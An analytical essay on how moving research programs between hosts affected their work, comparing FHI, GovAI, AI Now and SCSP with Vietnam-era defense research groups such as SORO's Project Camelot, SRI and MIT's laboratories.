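The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years, to study humanity's long-term prospects. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of FHI, and Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

A university can evidently shape a research agenda without forbidding any subject. In its early years FHI had little money, and its researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize. They sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, which also favored candidates with a conventional record.

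FHI's funding then changed while its host stayed the same. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg writes that this unrestricted money let the staff expand in the directions they thought most valuable. FHI grew to about 40 people, with new teams and training programs. The largest team in the institute came to be a new one working on AI governance under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who arrived in 2017.

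The host still decided whom FHI could hire. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people from disciplines other than philosophy. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Funding for new questions does little if the host will not let a program hire people to study them.

### Why GovAI left

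GovAI had changed hosts once before it left Oxford. It traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016, followed by Dafoe's program at Oxford in 2017, which became a center in 2018. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence from Oxford to June 2021.

GovAI explained its departure from Oxford in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford told the group that he could not hold both posts, and that the center's status at the university depended on his appointment. GovAI's leaders had already considered setting up a nonprofit, which would have much less administrative work and more room for new activities. Most of the group's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks by then.

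Sandberg writes more bluntly that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administrators imposed. Both accounts can be true, but Sandberg blames the administrators, whereas GovAI described, without complaint, a fairly ordinary rule against dual appointments. When GovAI gave its account, several people who hoped to join the new organization still needed the university's approval. Sandberg published his report in April 2024, days before FHI closed, when he could be franker and had more reason to be bitter.

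Neither account mentions a dispute over research questions. This makes GovAI a better test of how a host institution affects research than a program that left because its managers disliked its work. The test is imperfect because the group wanted to expand its activities anyway.

The move also continued after 2021. GovAI kept working in Oxford, at first in the same building as FHI, and moved to London only in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization", probably because another charity had handled its finances in between. A comparison of GovAI's work before and after the move might give different results depending on which of these dates is used.

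By leaving the university, GovAI may have lost some protection against conflicts of interest that the university's rule had provided. A reader of the announcement asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee would study the regulation of AI companies, which was on its research agenda. GovAI's representative replied that this research would continue, that staff would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict, and that no one sector should hold a majority on the board. GovAI later published its conflict-of-interest principles. By its 2025 report, Dafoe was no longer among its senior leaders or board members, and the funders it named were philanthropies and individual donors.

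GovAI kept its main funder when it changed host institutions. Open Philanthropy had supplied about four-fifths of the roughly $3.8 million that the EA Forum lists for GovAI up to July 2022, and it was still a funder in 2025. Changes in GovAI's work are therefore hard to attribute to a new donor, although Open Philanthropy may have wanted different things by then.

### GovAI's research before and after the move

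GovAI was advising governments well before it left Oxford. In Center for the Governance of AI's *About us*, written while it was still there, GovAI reported that its researchers advised governments and industry leaders on AI strategy and had spoken at events involving the European Commission, the UK House of Lords and the US Congress, among others. Its topics included the malicious use of AI and China's AI strategy, and its researchers drew on international security, law, public opinion and the history of technology.

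GovAI's turn toward policy began while it was still at Oxford. The best evidence for this is another of the representative's replies to the 2021 announcement, which said that most of GovAI's work had been "fairly foundational" but that research with concrete advice for policymakers had increased over the previous year or two. The representative said this was because the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of the staff had become interested in such work. As examples of its earlier policy work, GovAI linked to seven items, including a guide to the US government's tools for shaping AI development and a submission to a European Commission consultation.

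Four years later GovAI had 17 researchers and was spending $11.9 million a year. Its 2025 list contains 28 publications, reports and working papers, and eight other outputs such as commentaries and magazine articles. Longer research still outnumbered short policy pieces by more than three to one. The list does not separate journal articles from working papers, so it doesn't show how much of the research was peer reviewed.

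The subjects had changed more than the formats. Seven of the 28 titles concern AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Another seven concern how governments should regulate AI developers or how developers should manage risk. Three are about biological or chemical dangers. Other publications estimate the effect of language models on firms, measure how much AI speeds up legal work, and compare the cost of data centers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 36 titles mentions China or indicates a study of an earlier technology, although in 2021 GovAI had published a history of the failed Baruch Plan to control nuclear weapons.

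Staff departures may explain some of this. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the group's best-known early report on China's AI strategy, is now a professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Research topics also change with the technology, since few people needed rules for AI agents in 2019.

AI companies became more prominent as users of GovAI's work. In 2025 GovAI advised them on their safety frameworks, the policies in which a company sets limits on acceptable risk and explains how it will stay within them. GovAI also published work that these companies may dislike, including a critical analysis of policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model. It also argued that regulators should supervise the developers of the most advanced AI. This work is evidence against capture by the companies, though GovAI's list wouldn't include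 studies that its researchers decided not to propose.

### Oxford closes FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) stayed at Oxford after GovAI left and lost many of its researchers during the freeze. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in a short closing statement on its website. The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* reprinted a more direct comment from Bostrom, who described a "pressure to conform" and a "death by bureaucracy" and noted that most of the researchers by then were not philosophers.

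A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduced a brief statement that Oxford had given to the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" but did not give a reason for it. The university thanked the research team for an important contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue work in the field.

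Sandberg's report contains part of the case the faculty might have made. He concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with its hosts, and that its staff made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university. FHI also failed to reorganize well as it grew. A philosophy faculty with limited administrative capacity had become responsible for 40 people, many from other fields, and for the largest donation in its history. An administrator could have found this unmanageable without objecting to the research.

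Whatever the motive, the procedures were slow enough to affect the work. One of FHI's administrators counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Staff used the count as a joke unit of measurement. A program that needs to answer a minister's question within a week would have trouble under such a system.

FHI still managed a good deal of policy work at Oxford. Its staff spoke to the UK Parliament, advised several governments during the COVID-19 pandemic and took temporary posts in government. In 2021 they co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Sandberg's history therefore doesn't support the idea that groups begin giving policy advice only after they leave a university.

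The closure split up subjects that FHI had studied together. FHI's list of its key papers has sections on moral uncertainty, human enhancement, digital minds, the far future of civilization and AI governance. GovAI continued only the AI governance work. FHI's alumni said they would pursue the other subjects elsewhere, and many probably have, but nobody has to keep a joint record of what they finished or abandoned. The surviving lists also overlap, because FHI's nine AI governance papers include a 2022 essay on the atomic bomb that GovAI published after the split. Adding the two groups' outputs together would count it twice.

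### AI Now after New York University

The researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched AI Now at New York University in November 2017. At the time, Crawford also worked for Microsoft and Whittaker for Google. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six of the university's schools supported the institute, and it had partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union and other civil society groups. The provost, Katherine Fleming, said its work fitted the university's mission "to build knowledge" and praised its new ways of bringing together experts from different disciplines.

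While at the university, AI Now described itself as a center for understanding the social implications of AI. In *AI Now Institute*, its entry in the member list of the industry and civil society group Partnership on AI, it named four research areas: rights and liberties, labor and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure.

The AI Now Institute now says it has been independent since mid-2022, without giving a reason for the change, and that it takes no money from corporate donors. At its launch in 2017, Crawford spoke of AI's "extraordinary potential upsides" as well as its risks. The institute now describes its mission in far more combative language. It develops policy strategies against "unbridled commercial surveillance", the concentration of power in a few companies and a lack of public accountability. It looks for "actionable policy windows" and works with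 a coalition of allies.

The dates only weakly support the idea that independence let AI Now speak more freely about companies. In 2021, before the institute became independent, Whittaker published her essay on corporate capture, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it. The leadership also changed. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run AI Now, Whittaker is its chief advisor, and Crawford is not on its list of staff.

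AI Now's current audiences are easier to document. Its staff testified to Congress or city councils at least five times between May 2025 and October 2026. Kak opposed a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI rules at a House hearing, and Sarah Myers West testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). AI Now also held a panel with community organizers on using policy to stop the expansion of data centers. A university center could have done all of this, but an organization that plans its work around legislation doesn't have to justify the time to a dean who evaluates it by its journal articles.

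### From a congressional commission to a private foundation

The National Security Commission on AI closed because its fixed term ended, not because of the questions it studied. An online encyclopedia entry, *Special Competitive Studies Project*, dates the commission's dissolution to October 1, 2021. Four days later, Eric Schmidt announced its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another Schmidt foundation.

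Schmidt's stated reason was that the government "cannot be a passive actor, but it needs help". He said his work on the commission and on an earlier Pentagon advisory board had convinced him that the United States must compete in new ways. The model was a study project that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led, which also used private money to advise on national strategy.

Much of the commission's leadership moved to the new organization. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had led the commission with Schmidt, joined SCSP's board. Yll Bajraktari, who had also helped lead the commission, became chief executive. In a later statement to senators, he said SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission.

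When the work moved from the public commission to the private foundation, its subjects widened from AI to other emerging technologies and their effects on the economy and society. The goal of national advantage stayed much the same. SCSP announced in 2021 that it would recommend ways to strengthen America's global competitiveness. *The Special Competitive Studies Project*, a more recent description by SCSP, says the aim is for the country to "win the techno-economic competition" by 2030.

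The change in accountability was larger. Congress set the commission's subject and term, and the commission had to submit its recommendations to Congress. SCSP can choose its subjects, has no legal end date and gets its money from the family foundation of its chair, Eric Schmidt. It also has to find its own readers. Cyber Media Forum's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022) records that SCSP presented its first report to journalists on the day of its release. Schmidt chose the host, the staff and the mission together, so this case provides little evidence of how a new host affects a program that did not design that host.

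### Papers, briefs and the range of questions

| Group and period | Stated goal | Main work | Named audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI at Oxford, about 2019 | "Help humanity capture the benefits and mitigate the risks" of AI | Foundational research, policy reports | Governments, industry leaders |
| GovAI as a nonprofit, 2025 | "Help decision-makers navigate the transition" to advanced AI | 28 research papers and reports, 8 shorter pieces, fellowships | UK, EU and US officials; AI companies |
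| FHI at Oxford, 2020 | "Ensure a flourishing long-term future" | Books, papers, some policy reports | Scholars, governments, the public |
| FHI at its closing, 2024 | None | Final report and an archive | Future researchers |
| AI Now at New York University, from 2017 | Understand AI's "social implications" | Interdisciplinary research | Scholars, civil society groups |
| AI Now as a nonprofit, 2025–26 | "Redirect away from the current trajectory" | Policy reports, testimony, statements | Congress, city councils, allied groups |
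| NSCAI, 2018–21 | Recommendations on AI and national security | Official reports | Congress and the president |
| SCSP, from 2021 | "Strengthen America's long-term competitiveness" | Reports, press briefings, testimony | US leaders, senators, journalists |

AI Now's description of its own work fits the expectation that a group will write fewer papers and more policy briefs after leaving a university. GovAI fits this expectation poorly, since it already wrote policy reports at Oxford and still writes long research papers in London. Medvetz would expect a new think tank to turn to short, timely work, but GovAI may have felt less pressure to do so because philanthropies that wanted research already supported it.

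The range of questions also changed in different ways. GovAI's range is much narrower than FHI's was, but it covers more of AI policy than it used to, with new work on jobs, legal practice and energy costs. AI Now still studies health care, as it did at its launch, and now also has a fellow for data center policy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Sandberg calls a sibling of FHI, would be a natural comparison for GovAI. If the Centre's AI research also turned toward agents and economic effects after 2022, GovAI's departure from Oxford probably had little to do with its own turn toward those subjects.

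The stated goals are the least trustworthy part of the table, as mission statements usually are. In his survey of FHI's versions, Sandberg calls one "blander" and another "boastful" but insists that the actual aims stayed fairly clear. FHI's last version remained unchanged from 2020 partly because the institute lost the ability to update its own website in 2022. GovAI's wording barely changed when it left Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2021) still wanted to help "humanity" with the benefits and risks of AI. By its *Annual Report 2024*, GovAI aimed to help "institutions" instead, and a year later "decision-makers". If the new host caused this shift, the effect took about three years to appear in the mission statement.

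Public interest in AI grew enormously in those three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the UK government held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and the European Union passed a law on AI in 2024. Officials who had ignored the subject now needed advice. One of GovAI's leaders helped draft the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, a job that did not exist when GovAI was at Oxford. Applications for GovAI's fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. Any competent group would have gained official readers, wherever it was based.

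### National security without a defense host

GovAI and AI Now both began working on national security, though neither is hosted by a defense institution or lists a defense agency among its funders. By 2025 GovAI described threats to security as the central focus of its research. For 2026 it planned an office in Washington, more work for US policymakers, research on how states use AI for military purposes, and analysis relevant to American competitiveness. AI Now published a report by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, on the national security risks of weak AI safety frameworks, and its *AI Now Team Updates* announced a visiting fellow in economic and national security.

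The forecasting program's turn toward security under ARLIS and RAND therefore probably reflected, partly, a change in the whole field. But the two independent groups use the language of security for different ends, as their responses to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 show. GovAI set out to inform how the government carried out the plan, with research on measuring AI's effects on jobs and on building data centers. The AI Now Institute helped launch a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and called the administration's plan industry-backed.

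## Archives: defense research that left campus in the Vietnam era

The only public explanations of why GovAI and AI Now left their universities are short and come mostly from people who took part. Historians have much better records of an earlier group of departures. Around 1970, after protests against the Vietnam War, several organizations that did research for the US military left American universities but kept the Pentagon as their main funder. Many of their letters, contracts and internal memos are now in archives.

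Moving defense research off campus could remove academic oversight, and leave the work to its military sponsor, only if the university had been overseeing it. The best evidence on this comes from two organizations, the Army's Special Operations Research Office (SORO) at American University and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

### The design of Project Camelot

American University, in Washington, ran SORO under an Army contract. In 1964 SORO's social scientists began planning Project Camelot, which would have been the largest social science project in the United States since the Second World War. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) traces its history through the records of the university, the Army and the State Department.

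Camelot's planners wanted a model that could predict when a society would fall into internal war and identify the actions that might prevent it. They expected to spend $4 million to $6 million over three to four years, use about 140 person-years of professional work and write at least 40 reports by July 1968. This was only a feasibility study, and more money would probably follow if it succeeded.

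The researchers planned to spend the first year building a provisional model from existing theories of revolution. They relied most on the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who separated the events that set off a revolution, such as the founding of an insurgent group, from its underlying causes, such as deep divisions in a society. They would then test the model on 21 internal conflicts since 1940, from Argentina's revolution of 1943 to Turkey's military coup of 1960. Next, they would study five countries that seemed close to revolution, which as of February 1965 were likely to be Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Finally, they would test the model by studying a single country.

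Rex Hopper, a sociologist who studied Latin American revolutions, gave up his post at Brooklyn College to direct the project for SORO. He also feared a revolution in the United States, where he thought computers would put so many people out of work that democracy would give way to "militarized and cybernatized totalitarianism".

### One study with two purposes

Within about two months, SORO described Camelot in quite different terms to different readers. *Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints the summary for scholars that SORO released on December 4, 1964. The official task statement for the Army followed on December 17, and a detailed research design on February 1, 1965.

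| | Task statement for the Army | Summary for scholars and research design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Assist the Army in planning for appropriate advisory and assistance operations" | Find out whether a general model of social change is feasible |
| Promised result | Methods for predicting and influencing social change and internal war | "Major theoretical and methodological advances" |
| Main readers | Army officials | Social scientists who might take part |

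The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. In its summary for scholars, SORO disclosed who was funding Camelot and broadly why. It named the Army and the Defense Department as supporters and explained that the Army had a role in counterinsurgency, a label SORO considered misleading. It would have preferred a word that meant "insurgency prophylaxis". SORO also told scholars that the model should help to "predict and influence" political change.

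Neither account made clear which purpose would take priority if the two conflicted, and Camelot ended before anyone had to choose. An officer who needed advice on Peru by the spring would not have cared whether Eckstein's theory held in all 21 cases, while a theorist might have been pleased to prove that nobody can predict revolutions.

Some of the researchers later said Camelot also had an almost pacifist purpose. The sociologist Jessie Bernard wrote that it rested on the belief that people could achieve peacefully what they sought through violence. Her colleague Robert Boguslaw called it a search for nonmilitary solutions. Both wrote after the project had collapsed, when they had reputations to defend, so the planning papers are better evidence of its purpose. Still, Hopper's decision to leave his university suggests that he, at least, believed in it.

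Such double descriptions were common. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, recounts how students in a Stanford course that began in 1969 examined about 100 of the university's defense contracts. The professors emphasized broad scientific questions, while the officials monitoring the contracts emphasized narrower military applications. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder".

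### The scandal in Chile

In the spring of 1965, Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, arranged with SORO's leaders to ask about doing research in Chile while he was there on other business. Chile was not among the countries to be studied in Project Camelot. Nutini told Chilean scholars and officials that the National Science Foundation was paying for the project, and he falsely named eminent American sociologists as participants.

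Johan Galtung, a Scandinavian sociologist teaching in Chile, had turned down an invitation to join Camelot and had a copy of the task statement. He used it to show Chilean scholars that the Army sponsored the project. Newspapers on the left and the right denounced a "Pentagon plot", and a committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation.

Jorge Montes, a Communist deputy whose speech Horowitz reprinted, claimed that the United States was already spying under Camelot's name in nine countries, including Chile. Rohde found that Camelot never began collecting data, so that charge was wrong, but Montes was right that Nutini had disguised the project.

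The US ambassador, Ralph Dungan, had known nothing about Nutini's visit and sent an angry cable to Washington in mid-June. Someone, almost certainly at the State Department, then leaked the story to the press, and members of Congress demanded an inquiry. On July 8, 1965, hours before the inquiry was due to begin, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara canceled Camelot.

Rohde attributes the cancellation mainly to a turf war. State Department officials resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy, and their research bureau had $125,000 in 1965, while the Pentagon had more than $20 million for social research.

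The State Department also had substantive objections, and one had already changed Camelot. In May the department, which neither hosted nor funded the project, asked the Army to drop a planned study of French-Canadian separatism because it thought the study would offend Canada. The Army agreed on June 8, before the dispute in Chile reached Washington.

### Tighter controls before a new host

On July 9, the day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new task statement about the conditions that lead to communist insurgency. It told the staff to divide the subject into small studies and to stress each one's limited aim. SORO was to state the military relevance clearly in documents for the Army and, for outsiders, to use language that universities, foreign governments and the State Department would accept. Camelot had already been described in these two ways, and the Army now required the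 practice. A reader who later sorted SORO's titles by topic would have found a set of modest, unrelated studies, as the Army intended.

In August, Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, told the armed services to classify any document that implied US influence over a foreign government. The Army barred SORO's staff from speaking publicly about their work or contacting foreign scientists without its approval. SORO's director, Theodore Vallance, raised concerns about the researchers' freedom, but the Army kept the rule after the scandal passed. Lyle McAlister, who studied Latin American militaries as a subcontractor, said he had worked without restrictions until the Army's orders arrived.

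The State Department's new Foreign Affairs Research Council reviewed studies for military and foreign affairs agencies if they involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or other sensitive activities. The council refused only 6 of 284 studies in its first two years, but in its first year it attached conditions in 40 percent of cases, usually a higher level of classification or coordination with US officials abroad. Grants to academic institutions were exempt, so a professor with a Pentagon grant could avoid the review that applied to SORO's contract research, even though SORO was also at a university.

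SORO also lost many of its senior researchers. Congress cut its funding, which put as many as 50 jobs at risk. The deputy director of social research, Philip Sperling, left in 1965 to manage social research at the US foreign aid agency. Boguslaw, the director of research, moved to Washington University in St. Louis in 1966. His replacement, William Lybrand, resigned within weeks because his plans did not fit what he thought SORO "seems certain to become in the near future".

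SORO then became the Center for Research in Social Systems (CRESS), in 1966 according to Rohde and in 1965 according to archivists at American University. AWOL's *Two eras of protest* cites a 1966 report in which CRESS described research for the Army on the social dynamics of foreign societies. CRESS stayed at American University for several more years. According to the university's *Campus Protests*, members of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group, took over the university president's building on April 23, 1969, to protest the sponsorship of CRESS and of police training programs. Other students forcibly removed them later that day. After the protest, CRESS moved to the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit that does behavioral and social research under contract.

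Most of the new restrictions and the best-documented resignations therefore came three or four years before the move. Someone who compared SORO in 1964 with its successor in 1970 might blame the new host for changes that the Army and the Pentagon had made while American University was still in charge. Comparing the two years on either side of the move would avoid that mistake but would miss the most important change in the program's history.

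### Rohde, Solovey and Deitchman on Camelot

Mark Solovey regards Camelot as a turning point in social science. According to Rohde's summary, he argues in *Project Camelot and the 1960s Epistemological Revolution* (2001) that the scandal led scholars to question whether social science could be objective or separate from politics. If he is right, a change of values across the field could help explain why universities later pushed military research out.

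Rohde doubts that the scandal had this effect, and her evidence from 1965 and 1966 is strong. The sociologist William Goode called Camelot the most intellectually significant research project of the past decade. No American professional association publicly condemned it. In December 1965, at a joint meeting of anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists, an audience member suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems. The panel rejected the idea so forcefully that SORO's staff saw no need to defend themselves. Many scholars were angrier about the State Department's new reviews, which they regarded as censorship.

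Scholars' thinking can take more than a year or two to change, so this evidence does not rule out that Solovey's argument holds over a longer period. Anthropologists, for example, set up a committee on research ethics in November 1965 and later adopted nonbinding guidelines. But the Vietnam War escalated during the same years, and by the time students occupied buildings in 1969, it was a more obvious reason for their anger than a canceled project.

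Scholars also disagreed about Camelot's effect on government. The sociologist Robert Nisbet ridiculed its design but, in *Project Camelot* (1966), credited it with momentous results for government policy on social science. Later evidence suggests that those results were mostly new procedures. Ellen Herman, a historian excerpted alongside Horowitz, notes that SORO soon sponsored similar projects in Colombia and Peru. She adds that the Pentagon admitted four years later that it had ended none of its foreign-area research since the scandal. However, Rohde found that the US ambassador to Brazil had the Brazilian part of an Army-funded study canceled.

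*The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976) is by Seymour Deitchman, who was responsible for counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. It presents the Pentagon's social research as "a great experiment" whose later stages included a low-profile return and estrangement from universities. Deitchman blamed the State Department for the leaks and accused it of "bureaucratically oriented malevolence".

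Deitchman and Rohde agree about the turf war, but she used his book as a source, so her account does not independently confirm his. The departmental cables and memos she cites are better evidence. Deitchman relied partly on memory and often left out the names of scientists, officials and countries to spare people embarrassment, which makes some of his stories hard to check. He also warned readers that his own views pervaded the book. His account is most useful as a record of what Pentagon officials thought they were doing. Kerry Fosher, an anthropologist who wrote the foreword to the 2014 edition, strongly disagreed with how he characterized anthropologists' concerns, but she recognized the bureaucratic habits he described because she had seen them in her own work with the military decades later.

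In Rohde's account, the decisions that shaped SORO's research came from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. American University's administrators hardly appear.

### How SRI came to depend on defense contracts

Stanford's trustees created SRI in 1946 to do research for industry in the western United States. They elected its directors every year and could dissolve it. According to INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute*, Stanford's president, Donald Tresidder, feared that too much government work might limit academic freedom. But SRI had no endowment, and companies paid for less research than its founders had expected. It survived its early losses with about $600,000 in advances from the university, and a new director then sought military contracts.

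The figures below come from Leslie's history and an April 1969 dissenting report by the students Bauer and Cleaver. The last row comes from Washington Technology's *2014 Top 100* (2014), a ranking of government contractors. The figures measure different things, so only some rows are comparable.

| Year | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | Government work as a share of research | 23% |
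| December 1950 | Government work as a share of research | 45% |
| 1955 | Defense contracts as a share of income | About 50% |
| 1965 | Military contracts as a share of revenue | About 64% |
| 1969 | Military contracts compared with operating revenue | About 49% |
| 2014 | Defense as a share of government contract revenue | 64% |

The 1965 figure of 64 percent is calculated from two of Leslie's. Government contracts provided 82 percent of SRI's revenue, and 78 percent of that government revenue was military. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, equal to about half its gross operating revenues of $58 million. The value of contracts held in a year is not quite the same as revenue from them, but the military share had probably begun to fall before Stanford gave up control. Anyone who found a lower share in the early 1970s would have to allow for that decline.

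SRI's academic ties were thin for an organization that a university owned. Bauer and Cleaver counted 53 Stanford consultants working for SRI by 1968, and 14 SRI staff members who taught at the university. SRI had about 1,500 professional staff at the time. Its board included several leaders of defense companies and had decided in 1954 to strengthen SRI's defense work. The people with formal authority over SRI were therefore encouraging the change that Tresidder had feared.

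Bauer and Cleaver did not think SRI's civilian research was independent either. They pointed out that oil companies had paid for much of its early smog research. When residents of Monterey County complained about pollution from a power company's plant, an SRI scientist testified for the company, and biologists from Stanford's own marine station contradicted him. The company's president sat on SRI's board. Bauer and Cleaver were campaigning against SRI and chose their examples accordingly, but the case suggests that having fewer military contracts would not by itself have made SRI's research independent of its clients.

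### Conversion, restricted sale or unrestricted sale

Protesters began to target SRI in the mid-1960s over its work on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia. In October 1968 Stanford appointed a committee to study its relationship with SRI. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records* lists the committee's members as five faculty members, five students and two people the president chose.

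The committee split over three options. Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself with permanent restrictions on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other research they considered morally offensive. Some thought such restrictions would be too vague to enforce, and wanted Stanford to get the best price and spend the money on something useful. A radical minority, including Bauer and Cleaver, wanted conversion, in which the university would take control of SRI and redirect its research. These two would have ended research related to the war in Southeast Asia and to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not all military research.

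On April 9, 1969, protesters seized Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, where the university did much of its classified research. They held it for nine days and used its print shop to publish what they learned about the laboratory's contracts. On April 18, about 8,000 people attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research. Six days later, the academic senate adopted rules that effectively ended classified research on campus.

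In a poll, SRI's employees showed little support for any limits on their contracts and considerable support for a complete break with Stanford. Some disagreed. A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection of the protest movement's papers, includes a letter in which an SRI employee told the institute's president that the students deserved respect and that Stanford should keep SRI under new research guidelines.

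On May 13 the trustees chose to separate from SRI without restrictions, although protesters had asked for more control over it. The trustees hoped SRI would do more work on social problems, but they thought special limits would cripple a first-rate research organization. They also thought a merger would go against the wishes of SRI's staff and commit Stanford to contract research on a scale that did not belong in a university.

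Under the plan the trustees presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross operating revenues until the payments reached $25 million. At 1969 revenues, that was $580,000 a year, so full payment would have taken about 43 years. Stanford gave up its authority over SRI's military contracts but kept a small share of the income from them.

### The contracts that moved to SRI

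Stanford's ban on classified research led to a smaller but clearer example, in which a group of researchers kept their subject and sponsor and changed only their host. The university's Systems Techniques Laboratory closed in the fall of 1969, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts and another $300,000 in overhead payments. Six others started their own businesses.

The ban also affected only a small share of Stanford's defense work. The Stanford Electronics Laboratories held about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rules, about 12 percent of the university's $16.4 million in military contracts that year. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, later argued that the Pentagon designed even its university research programs to meet projected military needs. A university could therefore end its secret research and still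 do research that the military had planned.

### SRI's military work after the separation

SRI tested tactics for the Army, evaluated more than 250 systems for the Navy, and ran a center for strategic studies. According to INFORMS, all three programs began in or around the 1950s and continued through the separation into the 1980s. This suggests continuity, although Aviation Week reported in July 1969 that SRI was taking a "fresh direction" as an independent organization. The strategic studies center started without a specific military sponsor, so some of SRI's interest in military questions came from its own staff.

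Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank*, published after the separation, also described SRI as doing highly classified research for the military. The article put SRI's revenues for the previous year at $70 million. By 1981 they had grown to $163 million, according to Woodward's *SRI International, Inc*.

None of this shows what share of SRI's work was military in the 1970s. SRI could have kept its old programs while civilian research grew around them. The closest long-term figures cover only government work, of which the military supplied 78 percent in 1965 and 64 percent in 2014. That decline is modest, and the 1970 change of ownership is only one of many possible causes over those 49 years. SRI had also acquired a large industrial laboratory by 2014.

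SRI had little financial reason to abandon military clients. *Planning for research freedom at SRI* (Cook, 1980) describes an organization whose board chose its own successors and whose income came from contracts, with no endowment. SRI had faced the same financial pressure in the late 1940s, when it first turned to the government for work. Independence ended the university trustees' control over SRI but gave it no new source of discretionary money.

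SRI also continued to use the campus for a time after the separation. In February 1971, protesters objected that SRI was running war research on the university's computers, according to documents in the A3M Reunion collection.

### MIT's two laboratories

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) allows a useful comparison because it kept one large defense laboratory and gave up another. Its Instrumentation Laboratory had designed guidance systems for Navy missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. After protests in 1969, MIT decided to separate from the laboratory. It became independent in 1973 as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and continued to design guidance systems for the Navy's submarine missiles. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which still works mainly for the Defense Department.

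Lincoln Laboratory and Draper Laboratory both stayed in military research, although only Draper left MIT. MIT chose which one to keep, so the comparison is not a fair experiment. Guidance engineers also have fewer ways to change their subject than policy analysts do. But if a university host had strongly restrained military work, Lincoln should have moved away from defense more than Draper did.

### Academic oversight before and after

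The inference about oversight is half right. The military sponsors did stay with Draper, SRI and the contracts from Stanford's closed laboratory, but academic oversight had been weak or recent. Stanford's electronics laboratories had run a study of electronic surveillance for the CIA for eight years before the administration admitted it under pressure in 1966. A faculty committee then spent a year studying classified research and found little wrong with it. The academic senate did not impose real limits until April 1969, and within months staff and contracts had left for SRI. The Army silenced SORO's researchers while they were still at American University.

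Involving scholars did not guarantee oversight. After Camelot, the Pentagon paid more than $40,000 for the first year of a new advisory committee on behavioral science at the National Academy of Sciences. Brown wanted technical advice, but he mainly wanted help making sensitive projects acceptable to foreign governments and scholars. He noted that how a task was phrased could make a difference. The committee also helped the Pentagon and social scientists resist the State Department's reviews.

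When the research moved off campus, outsiders lost the chance to interfere with it. Students and faculty at Stanford could obtain documents, occupy a laboratory, and vote on rules that the university had to take seriously. They had no such influence over an independent SRI. This matters most for questions that a sponsor would rather avoid, because protesters and critical colleagues were the most likely to raise them. It is harder to say whether Stanford could have used conversion to change SRI's research. Staff left when the university banned classified contracts, which suggests that many SRI researchers would have left under conversion.

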